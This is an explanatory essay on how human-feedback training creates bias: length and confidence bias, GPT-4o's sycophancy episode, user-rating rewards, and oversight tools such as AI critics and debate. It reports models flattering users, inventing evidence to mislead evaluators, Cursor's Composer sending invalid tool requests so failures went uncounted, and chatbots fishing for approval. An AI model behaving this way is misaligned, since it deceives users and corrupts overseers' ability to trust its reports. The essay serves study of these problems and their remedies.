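A mild bias can have a large effect after training. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, length alone then raises an answer's score by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model, is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a long answer by (0.6/0.4)^(1/0.1), or about 58. A model that used to write long and short answers equally often would write long ones 98% of the time. OpenAI set β at 0.02, which would exaggerate the bias far more if training reached the best policy, but developers stop well before that.

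Confidence is harder to deal with than length because a program can't count it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked models to answer the same kinds of request either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. One group of crowd workers rated quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers sounded. The ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. The researchers also checked a sample for errors and found that the crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. The crowd workers marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

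The correlation alone wouldn't prove a bias, since good answers may also sound confident. The missed errors are better evidence, although the researchers whose judgements served as the standard knew what they were testing. The assertiveness of a model's explanations is also a poor guide to its internal certainty. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.064 between the two.

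Hosking and colleagues also worked out what influenced the overall ratings. Refusing to answer lowered a rating most, while factual errors and misreadings of the request had much less effect. Annotators agreed most on refusals and least on factual errors, probably because a refusal is obvious and checking a fact takes effort.

Instructions can push the bias the other way. OpenAI had told its contractors to reward humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is why InstructGPT hedged too much. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

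### What the datasets reward

Hosking and colleagues had to decide in advance which qualities to test, whereas Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used a program to find them. The program turns each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe these differences using 32 features, of which about four apply to any one pair. A language model reads pairs with high values of a feature and names the feature, for instance "uses emojis". A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

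The researchers applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. These are some of the effects they found:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
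| Anthropic's comparisons | Helps with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement, not guidance | +10 points |
| Community Alignment, conversations about values | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

Results like the one in the last row are easy to misread. Three-quarters of the Community Alignment annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and they were probably not hostile to the environment. Sustainability wasn't relevant to what they had asked. But a reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalize it everywhere, including in answers to questions about the environment.

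Some datasets also contradict each other. Flippant jokes help an answer win on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in Anthropic's data. Developers often mix such datasets to get more comparisons, but the conflicting preferences may partly cancel out.

The LMArena refusals were mostly of toxic requests, where users had voted for the model that complied. A reward model trained on these votes picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would score 25%. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons that showed the feature most strongly. This raised the score to 46.2% with no measurable loss elsewhere, an improvement that collecting more votes from the same users could not have produced.

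The features are correlations, and their names are a language model's summaries. They also leave some of the annotators' behaviour unexplained. On average, they captured about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance.

### When people want different things

A single reward model treats disagreement between groups as noise. If 70% of people want bullet points and 30% want paragraphs, the comparisons look the same as if everyone wanted bullet points but chose wrongly 30% of the time. The loss is lowest when bullet points score 0.85 higher. With β at 0.1, a policy that began with an even mix would end up writing paragraphs about once in 4,800 answers, so 30% of users would almost never get the format they wanted. The choices also don't record how much anyone cares, so a slight preference in the majority can override a strong one in the minority.

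The developer's choice of contractors determines which group is the majority. Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey about themselves, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%). Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model reflects these contractors' preferences, the researchers' own instructions, and the requests of customers admitted from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. The second group of contractors also liked the results, but they came from the same two vendors, so their approval is weak evidence of what the wider public would think.

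One remedy is to estimate each annotator's preferences separately. The Community Alignment data record who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could give each annotator their own weight for each feature, drawn towards the average when that person had made few choices. Annotators differed most over paragraphs and bullet points. Most disliked paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred them. When the model learned a personal weight for this feature alone, from up to 16 of a person's conversations, its predictions of that person's other choices improved by up to 1.1% on a standard measure.

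That is a small gain. The researchers could have personalised more features, but they chose formatting because a mistake there does little harm, whereas adapting to someone's politics could leave them hearing only their own views. They tested only whether they could predict choices, and did not train a chatbot to act on the predictions.

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) try to learn more from each choice by asking people about the reasons for it. A language model lists reasons someone might pick either option and condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. After each choice, the person sees what the system has inferred about them on a few of these dimensions and can remove or correct it. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, using the named dimensions improved predictions of choices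 the system hadn't seen, and people's corrections improved them further. Participants also preferred the resulting profiles of themselves.

Neither experiment involved chatbot answers, which may be harder. The named dimensions accounted for 14% to 17% of the variation between options for dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for answers written by language models.

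## GPT-4o's flattery and the use of user ratings as a reward

InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged answers to other people's requests, whereas ChatGPT's users can rate answers to their own with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and do so without being paid. In April 2025, OpenAI added these ratings to the reward for GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

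### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o. Staff tested many small changes to the training separately and combined the promising ones. They then trained the model with supervised fine-tuning, followed by RL with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update included changes to the use of memory, fresher data and user feedback, one of which was an additional reward calculated from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

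The automated tests before release looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which the company compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results, and it chose to rely on the results.

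Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers of the new version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said that this team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing.

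The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. According to OpenAI, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

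### What caused it

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short note from 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer, more cautious account three days later, it reported that the update had added the new reward and that the release tests had missed the problem. Its "early assessment" was that the changes together had probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably made the shift worse. Neither account reports the obvious test, a training run without the new reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from inside the company, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

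User ratings can't explain all of the flattery if OpenAI first added them to the reward in April. GG, the version that OpenAI restored, dated from late March, and chief executive Sam Altman had already described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

A hypothetical example shows how adding a reward based on user ratings could make a model more flattering. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.3 above a flattering one, while the user-rating reward scores the flattering answer 0.5 above the honest one. If the user-rating reward has 10% of the total weight and the main reward has the rest, the honest answer scores higher overall by 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.22. If the user-rating reward has 40%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.02. Training then pushes the model towards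 flattery, even though the main reward's scores haven't changed.

### From 55% to 88%

A reward can also produce sycophancy when annotators have only a slight preference for agreement. Suppose they see two equally good answers, one of which agrees with the user, and choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. As with annotators' liking for long answers, training can turn this into a much larger bias. Agreement raises an answer's score by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With β, the price of moving away from the original model, at 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of

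$$e^{0.20/0.1} \approx 7.4$$

A model that used to agree half the time would now agree about 88% of the time.

The effect depends heavily on how often the original model endorsed a given false claim. If it did so only 1% of the time, the same bonus would raise that to 7%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this result. The change in the rate of agreement is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the original model's chance of agreeing, so the rate barely changes when the original model almost always gives the correct answer, whatever the user believes.

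They also work out which human choices create the bonus. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one matter, and the bonus depends on the average log-odds of choosing agreement, not on how often annotators choose it. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth, where the mistake is glaring, they choose the correction 95% of the time. The average is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94, or −0.11. Light training on this reward would therefore make the model agree less, even though annotators usually chose agreement. Heavier training can reverse that if a few agreeing answers have very high scores, because the exponential gives them more and more weight.

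To see how often rewards favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong belief to each. They generated 64 answers per question that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the endorsements scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the questions where endorsements had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. This is good support for the mechanism, although the researchers didn't test all of it by changing human labels and retraining a model.

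### How much annotators favour agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues had already looked for this bias in human data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 describe how the two answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential. The 55% in the example is therefore realistic. Truthful answers also had an advantage, so the two effects often compete.

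The same team tested what happens when they do, using 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 preferred a persuasive endorsement of the misconception to a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the endorsement 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also tended to choose the explained correction, and did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. (The endorsements were unusually persuasive, since the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.)

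Training on human preferences made some kinds of sycophancy worse, but not all. During Claude 2's RL, the model became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated fewer mistakes than the original model's. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before RL began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning must have contributed.

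A larger analysis gives more reason to doubt that annotators simply like flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement with sound claims, which a good assistant should offer, from agreement with bad ones. A language model graded how strongly each answer in three datasets agreed with the user. The last column covers only wrong claims about morals or relationships. It shows how much more often the preferred answer was the one that agreed more strongly with the user than the one that agreed less strongly.

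| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Difference on wrong moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59%, 59% and 52% of the time, in many cases because the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human preferences contain a signal for sycophancy, but that it depends on the dataset and the kind of claim. They didn't train models on the data, though, and the 55% example shows why a small preference for agreement can still matter. The effect of training depends largely on whether the reward model learns to reward agreement only when the user is right or in all cases.

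### When the user is the judge

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Someone with a mistaken belief tends to prefer the answer that shares it, whereas a separate annotator may not hold that belief. Nobody has tested this directly. The Chatbot Arena figure is consistent with the conjecture, since voters there write their own prompts, but the three datasets differ in many other ways. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up clicks are close to the worst source of a reward meant to discourage sycophancy.

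Users also rate how an answer feels at the time, before they find out whether it was good advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use that model again, both of which an A/B test would have counted as successes.

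Meta ran the clearest published experiment on ratings as a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The hearts cluster in personal conversations and writing, and often come at the end of a friendly chat, so they are a poor measure of most of what the chatbot does. Even so, a reward model trained on a million examples could predict which new versions of the chatbot would receive more hearts. Across ten versions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

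The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had rewards for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with a weight of 0.1 on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the version with a weight of 0, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. At a base rate of 0.1%, that 28% increase is a rise from 10 hearts per 10,000 messages to about 13.

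The chatbot became more cheerful and bubbly. With too much weight on hearts, it also learned to end conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", which attract hearts without helping anyone. Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight on hearts rose. Safety scores fell in both versions, partly because users rarely give hearts to refusals, even justified ones. Filtering unsafe examples out of the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to limit the decline. OpenAI believed that its own main reward had served a similar purpose before the April update weakened it.

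### Learning from what users accept

Some companies can observe what people do with an output instead of asking whether they like it. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Tab model this way. As a programmer types, the model predicts the next change to the code, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Only some lead to a suggestion, but even a small fraction would far outnumber the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta paid for to train Llama 2.

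Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of being useful. The policy-gradient method needs outputs from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the responses takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

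The model that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

The rate at which users accept suggestions is also a flawed measure of their quality. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that optimising Copilot for the highest acceptance rate risked favouring many short, simple suggestions. A programmer may also accept code and delete it a minute later. GitHub therefore began counting how many of the accepted characters stayed in the code.

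Cursor extended the method to Composer, a model for longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and can release an improved version every five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

Composer also found ways to avoid bad scores. The training system originally discarded any attempt in which the model sent a tool an invalid request, such as a broken command to read a file. Composer learned to send invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, so that the failures didn't count. It also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers noticed both behaviors and changed the reward.

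These failures resemble Meta's goodbye messages, but they were easier to catch because programmers have a task to finish and soon notice if the model stops editing their code. Someone who is told that their business plan is brilliant may take months to find out that it isn't.

### Careless clicks

User ratings are also noisy, since nobody pays users to read both answers before picking one. Hidden test questions, a common check on paid annotators, don't work here because users choose their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to identify careless users afterwards. The chatbot shows each user answers from two models, one known to be better. If careful people prefer the better model's answer 90% of the time, a fully attentive user will choose it in about 45 of 50 comparisons. A user who clicks at random will choose it in about 25, and most users fall in between.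 An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from these totals, and the developer drops the least attentive users.

In one test, a model trained on all the labels beat the original 63% of the time. Dropping the least attentive fifth of users raised that to 67%. In three other tests, the gains ranged from 1 to 6 percentage points. Filtering didn't help when both answers came from the same model, because careful and careless users then have the same expected totals.

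The 400 users in these experiments were simulated, with a reward model making the careful choices and a coin flip making the careless ones, which is the behaviour the algorithm assumes. More importantly, the method detects inattention, which mostly averages out, and leaves shared biases in place. If the better model also flatters more, someone who always votes for flattery will look like an ideal annotator.

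### Current rates and remedies

The most recent broad measurement also comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who sent 3,298 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement to 14 models released between 2024 and early 2026. The rate of unwarranted agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. It averaged 34% when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it. A language model graded the answers and matched people's judgements on about 92% of a test sample.

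Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the average rate by 7 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else had little effect. In 2025, OpenAI had seen ChatGPT's memory of past conversations worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. These results suggest a broad effect, though the profiles were fictional and the messages were meant to be difficult.

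Sharma and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no new human labels. They added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before the reward model scored it. The same reward model then consistently picked less sycophantic answers. It still fell well short of a perfect judge, so the request drew out some of what the model had learned about truth but couldn't add to that knowledge.

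Shapira and colleagues derive a more targeted correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. The penalty should be just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement. In the example with the 55% preference, the penalty is 0.20, which would keep the model agreeing half the time, as it did before training. They prove that this correction changes the outcome of training as little as possible, but they didn't test it on a real model. To apply the penalty, a program would have to recognise both false beliefs and agreement with them, and a model in training could learn to exploit the program's mistakes, for instance by hinting at agreement.

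Another option is to change the comparisons themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers draw annotators from a wider population, check the finished dataset before training, and reweight it so that the pressure to agree isn't concentrated in cases where the user needs correcting.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let volunteers try some versions early, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. In August 2025 it replaced the default model with GPT-5, which was less validating. Outside experts judged GPT-5 safer, but some users found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

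## Evaluators who approved wrong answers

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but the answer may be wrong. A developer can instead pay evaluators to judge whether answers are correct. Evaluators may still approve wrong answers because they lack the time to check them or the knowledge to see the mistake. Paying for more hours can fix only the lack of time.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF made a model's wrong answers harder to spot, although a later review of their code has put the result in doubt.

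### Three minutes to check an answer

The experiment had a reading task and a programming task. In the reading task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem, and there were 34 tests per problem on average. People working without a time limit had supplied the right answers and the tests.

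The evaluators for the reading task were 35 native English speakers hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. No evaluator knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, or saw the same question twice.

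Wen and colleagues tried three rewards meant to resemble ordinary human feedback. For reading, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, there weren't enough human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in its set. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all simple.

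| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after RLHF, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the comparison uses the same questions. In the first row, evaluators did worse than random guessing after RLHF.

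The evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. On the reading task they used the full three minutes both times, and on the programs they spent slightly longer after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests. But the wrong answers had become more convincing. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and it made up evidence that people believed. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented.

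After RLHF, the programs were more tangled and had fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first. In one pair of wrong programs, the one written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find. The one written afterwards passed 26.8% of the full set but every test the evaluators tried.

### How this can happen without any instruction to deceive

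Suppose a programming problem is too hard for the model, so that all its attempts are wrong. Of these, 20% handle the simple cases and pass the two simplest tests, and 80% don't. The passing attempts get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. If training makes passing attempts ten times as likely relative to failing ones, their share becomes

$$\frac{10 \times 0.2}{10 \times 0.2 + 0.8} \approx 71\%$$

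The model still never solves the problem, but an evaluator who tries only simple cases will now approve 71% of its programs instead of 20%. A program that only looks correct under a quick check earns the same reward as a correct one, and on hard problems it is much easier to write. Nobody told the model to mislead anyone, and it doesn't need to know what an evaluator is to learn this.

When Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward, accuracy rose and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, not RL itself, caused the problem. A developer who had all 34 tests would use them, but no such tests exist for most of what people ask a chatbot.

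Researchers disagree about how closely the rewards resembled real human feedback. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs, which they believe made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the bugs in one experiment, reran it, and found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. But the numbers in the table are now weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF leads models to mislead people, at least until someone repeats the other experiments with the bugs fixed.

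Even with perfect code, the study's design couldn't separate the effects of too little time from those of too little knowledge. A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,750 words, which takes 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and the evaluators had three minutes. People without a time limit had answered the same questions correctly, so the evaluators on the reading task were mainly short of time. Some of the students judging code may not have known enough to assess a hard algorithm, but with more time they could also have written harder tests. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so it's unclear whether wrong answers would still have become more convincing to someone with half an hour.

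### A second model that looks for mistakes

One way to help evaluators is to show them a critique of the answer. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques. Two years later, the company tried this on code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that quotes parts of an answer and comments on what is wrong with them. One program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only that the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that files in a folder such as "/safedir2" would also pass this check.

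Training a critic raises the same problem, because someone has to judge the critiques. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, addressed this by paying contractors to hide bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors were supposed to make each bug subtle enough that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts. The same person then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they had planted the bug, they knew what a good critique should mention, even if they would never have found the bug themselves. CriticGPT then learned from these rankings through RLHF.

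For comparison, other contractors reviewed code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did, though the paper shows these results only in a bar chart, without exact percentages. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself. ChatGPT's own bugs were easier for people because a contractor had already caught each of them once.

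McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why the contractors missed so much, in order of importance. The contractors wrote short reviews with few comments, they sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, such as how a particular Python library works, and some of the bugs were hard to spot. They had 50 minutes per review, so they were under much less time pressure than Wen's students. More time would probably have helped with the first problem but not much with the second.

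Some contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that a second contractor preferred the resulting reviews to unaided ones more than 60% of the time. On planted bugs, these teams were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone, but they raised fewer false alarms. CriticGPT reported imaginary bugs and trivial complaints much more often than unaided people did, and the teams' rate was in between. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more imaginary ones, so a developer has to choose how many false alarms to accept.

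Some contractors believed the false alarms and labelled good code as bad. The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique in view, and in 24% of cases found a flaw that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rerated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some of those lower ratings may also have come from people believing wrong critiques, but the first contractor had clearly missed some flaws.

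In a separate test on difficult competition problems, critiques from an early version of the model made no significant difference. Contractors saw two solutions to a problem and had 20 minutes to pick the one that worked, without running either. The team suspects that a single attempt at a critique was too little effort, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce one working solution. The team also never tested whether labels made with CriticGPT's help train a better model, because this would have been too expensive. Training could even suffer if critiques lead all contractors to make the same mistakes.

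By late 2025, OpenAI had a more capable reviewer in daily use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a model that can search a whole code base and run programs. It comments only when the expected benefit of a comment exceeds the cost of checking it plus the expected cost of a false alarm. Suppose that a real bug would cost five hours later on, that checking a comment takes an hour, and that a false alarm wastes another half hour. If the comment is right with probability *p*, its value in hours is

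$$5p - 1 - 0.5(1-p)$$

which is positive when *p* is above about 27%. If checking took only six minutes, the comment would be worth making at 11%. The reviewer is therefore only as useful as people's ability to check its comments quickly.

That ability is limited even among experts. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz said that experienced engineers hired to evaluate the reviewer found it very hard to tell whether its comments were right when they hadn't written the code. Trębacz had the same trouble even with familiar code, and more than once dismissed a comment, then found after an hour's work that it was correct.

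Programmers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is better evidence that the comments were right than people saying a critique looks good, but it isn't proof. OpenAI says it worries that programmers will treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

### Two models arguing before a judge

A single critic can mislead an evaluator who lacks the knowledge to check its claims. In 2018, OpenAI researchers proposed debate, a method in which two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a person judges which is right. The researchers hoped that the judge wouldn't have to find the flaw in a wrong answer, because the opposing model would have an incentive to point it out.

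Early results on debate were mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews a series of reading experiments. At first, short debates didn't make judges more accurate. Debate did beat advice from a single model when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but that gap in knowledge is artificial, because the judge could close it if given the text and time to read it. Without a hidden text, debate didn't consistently beat judges answering by themselves.

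Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded exploratory research. In one group, each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange of about 600 words between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, one copy argued for a single statement, which could be true or false, and answered the participant's questions. Accuracy in that group fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

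The debate group started below 50%, so people who answered at random the second time would also have seemed to improve. It is more cautious to compare the final scores, where the debate group was about nine points ahead. The change on related questions, from 50.6% to 58.4%, wasn't statistically significant, although the paper presents the benefit as carrying over to them. Combining several people's choices in a weighted vote gave the best result, a rise from 45.8% to 65.3%. That is a real improvement for people who know little about the subject, but about a third of the labels would still be wrong.

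Evaluators' existing beliefs also interfere with their judgement. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment on claims about COVID-19, in which mainstream and sceptical participants were 70.1% accurate with debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of other kinds of help, in fields where participants were unlikely to have knowledge the model lacked. None of these kinds of help did better overall than letting people talk to the model. When a model is very accurate, a less knowledgeable person can add little.

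These experiments tested judges but didn't train models on their verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model on maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge instead of people. Without debate, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. Wen and colleagues reported the same pattern, but with judges who lacked time rather than ability. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers. Accuracy with the critic also held up as training continued, which may be more useful than the two extra points, because a developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

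In early runs, however, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers limited the critic to 150 words, which solved the problem but left less room for a careful argument. Human annotators favour length too, so debates judged by people may need similar limits.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

The other approach is to train a capable model on labels that include mistakes and test whether it can still learn the right lesson. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model in place of the human evaluator. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels. The small model represents an evaluator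 who lacks knowledge rather than time, since extra time wouldn't help it.

The measure of success is the share of the gap between the small model and the perfectly taught one that the student recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the weak teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the share of the gap recovered is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or one half. A student that copied all of its teacher's answers, including the errors, would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

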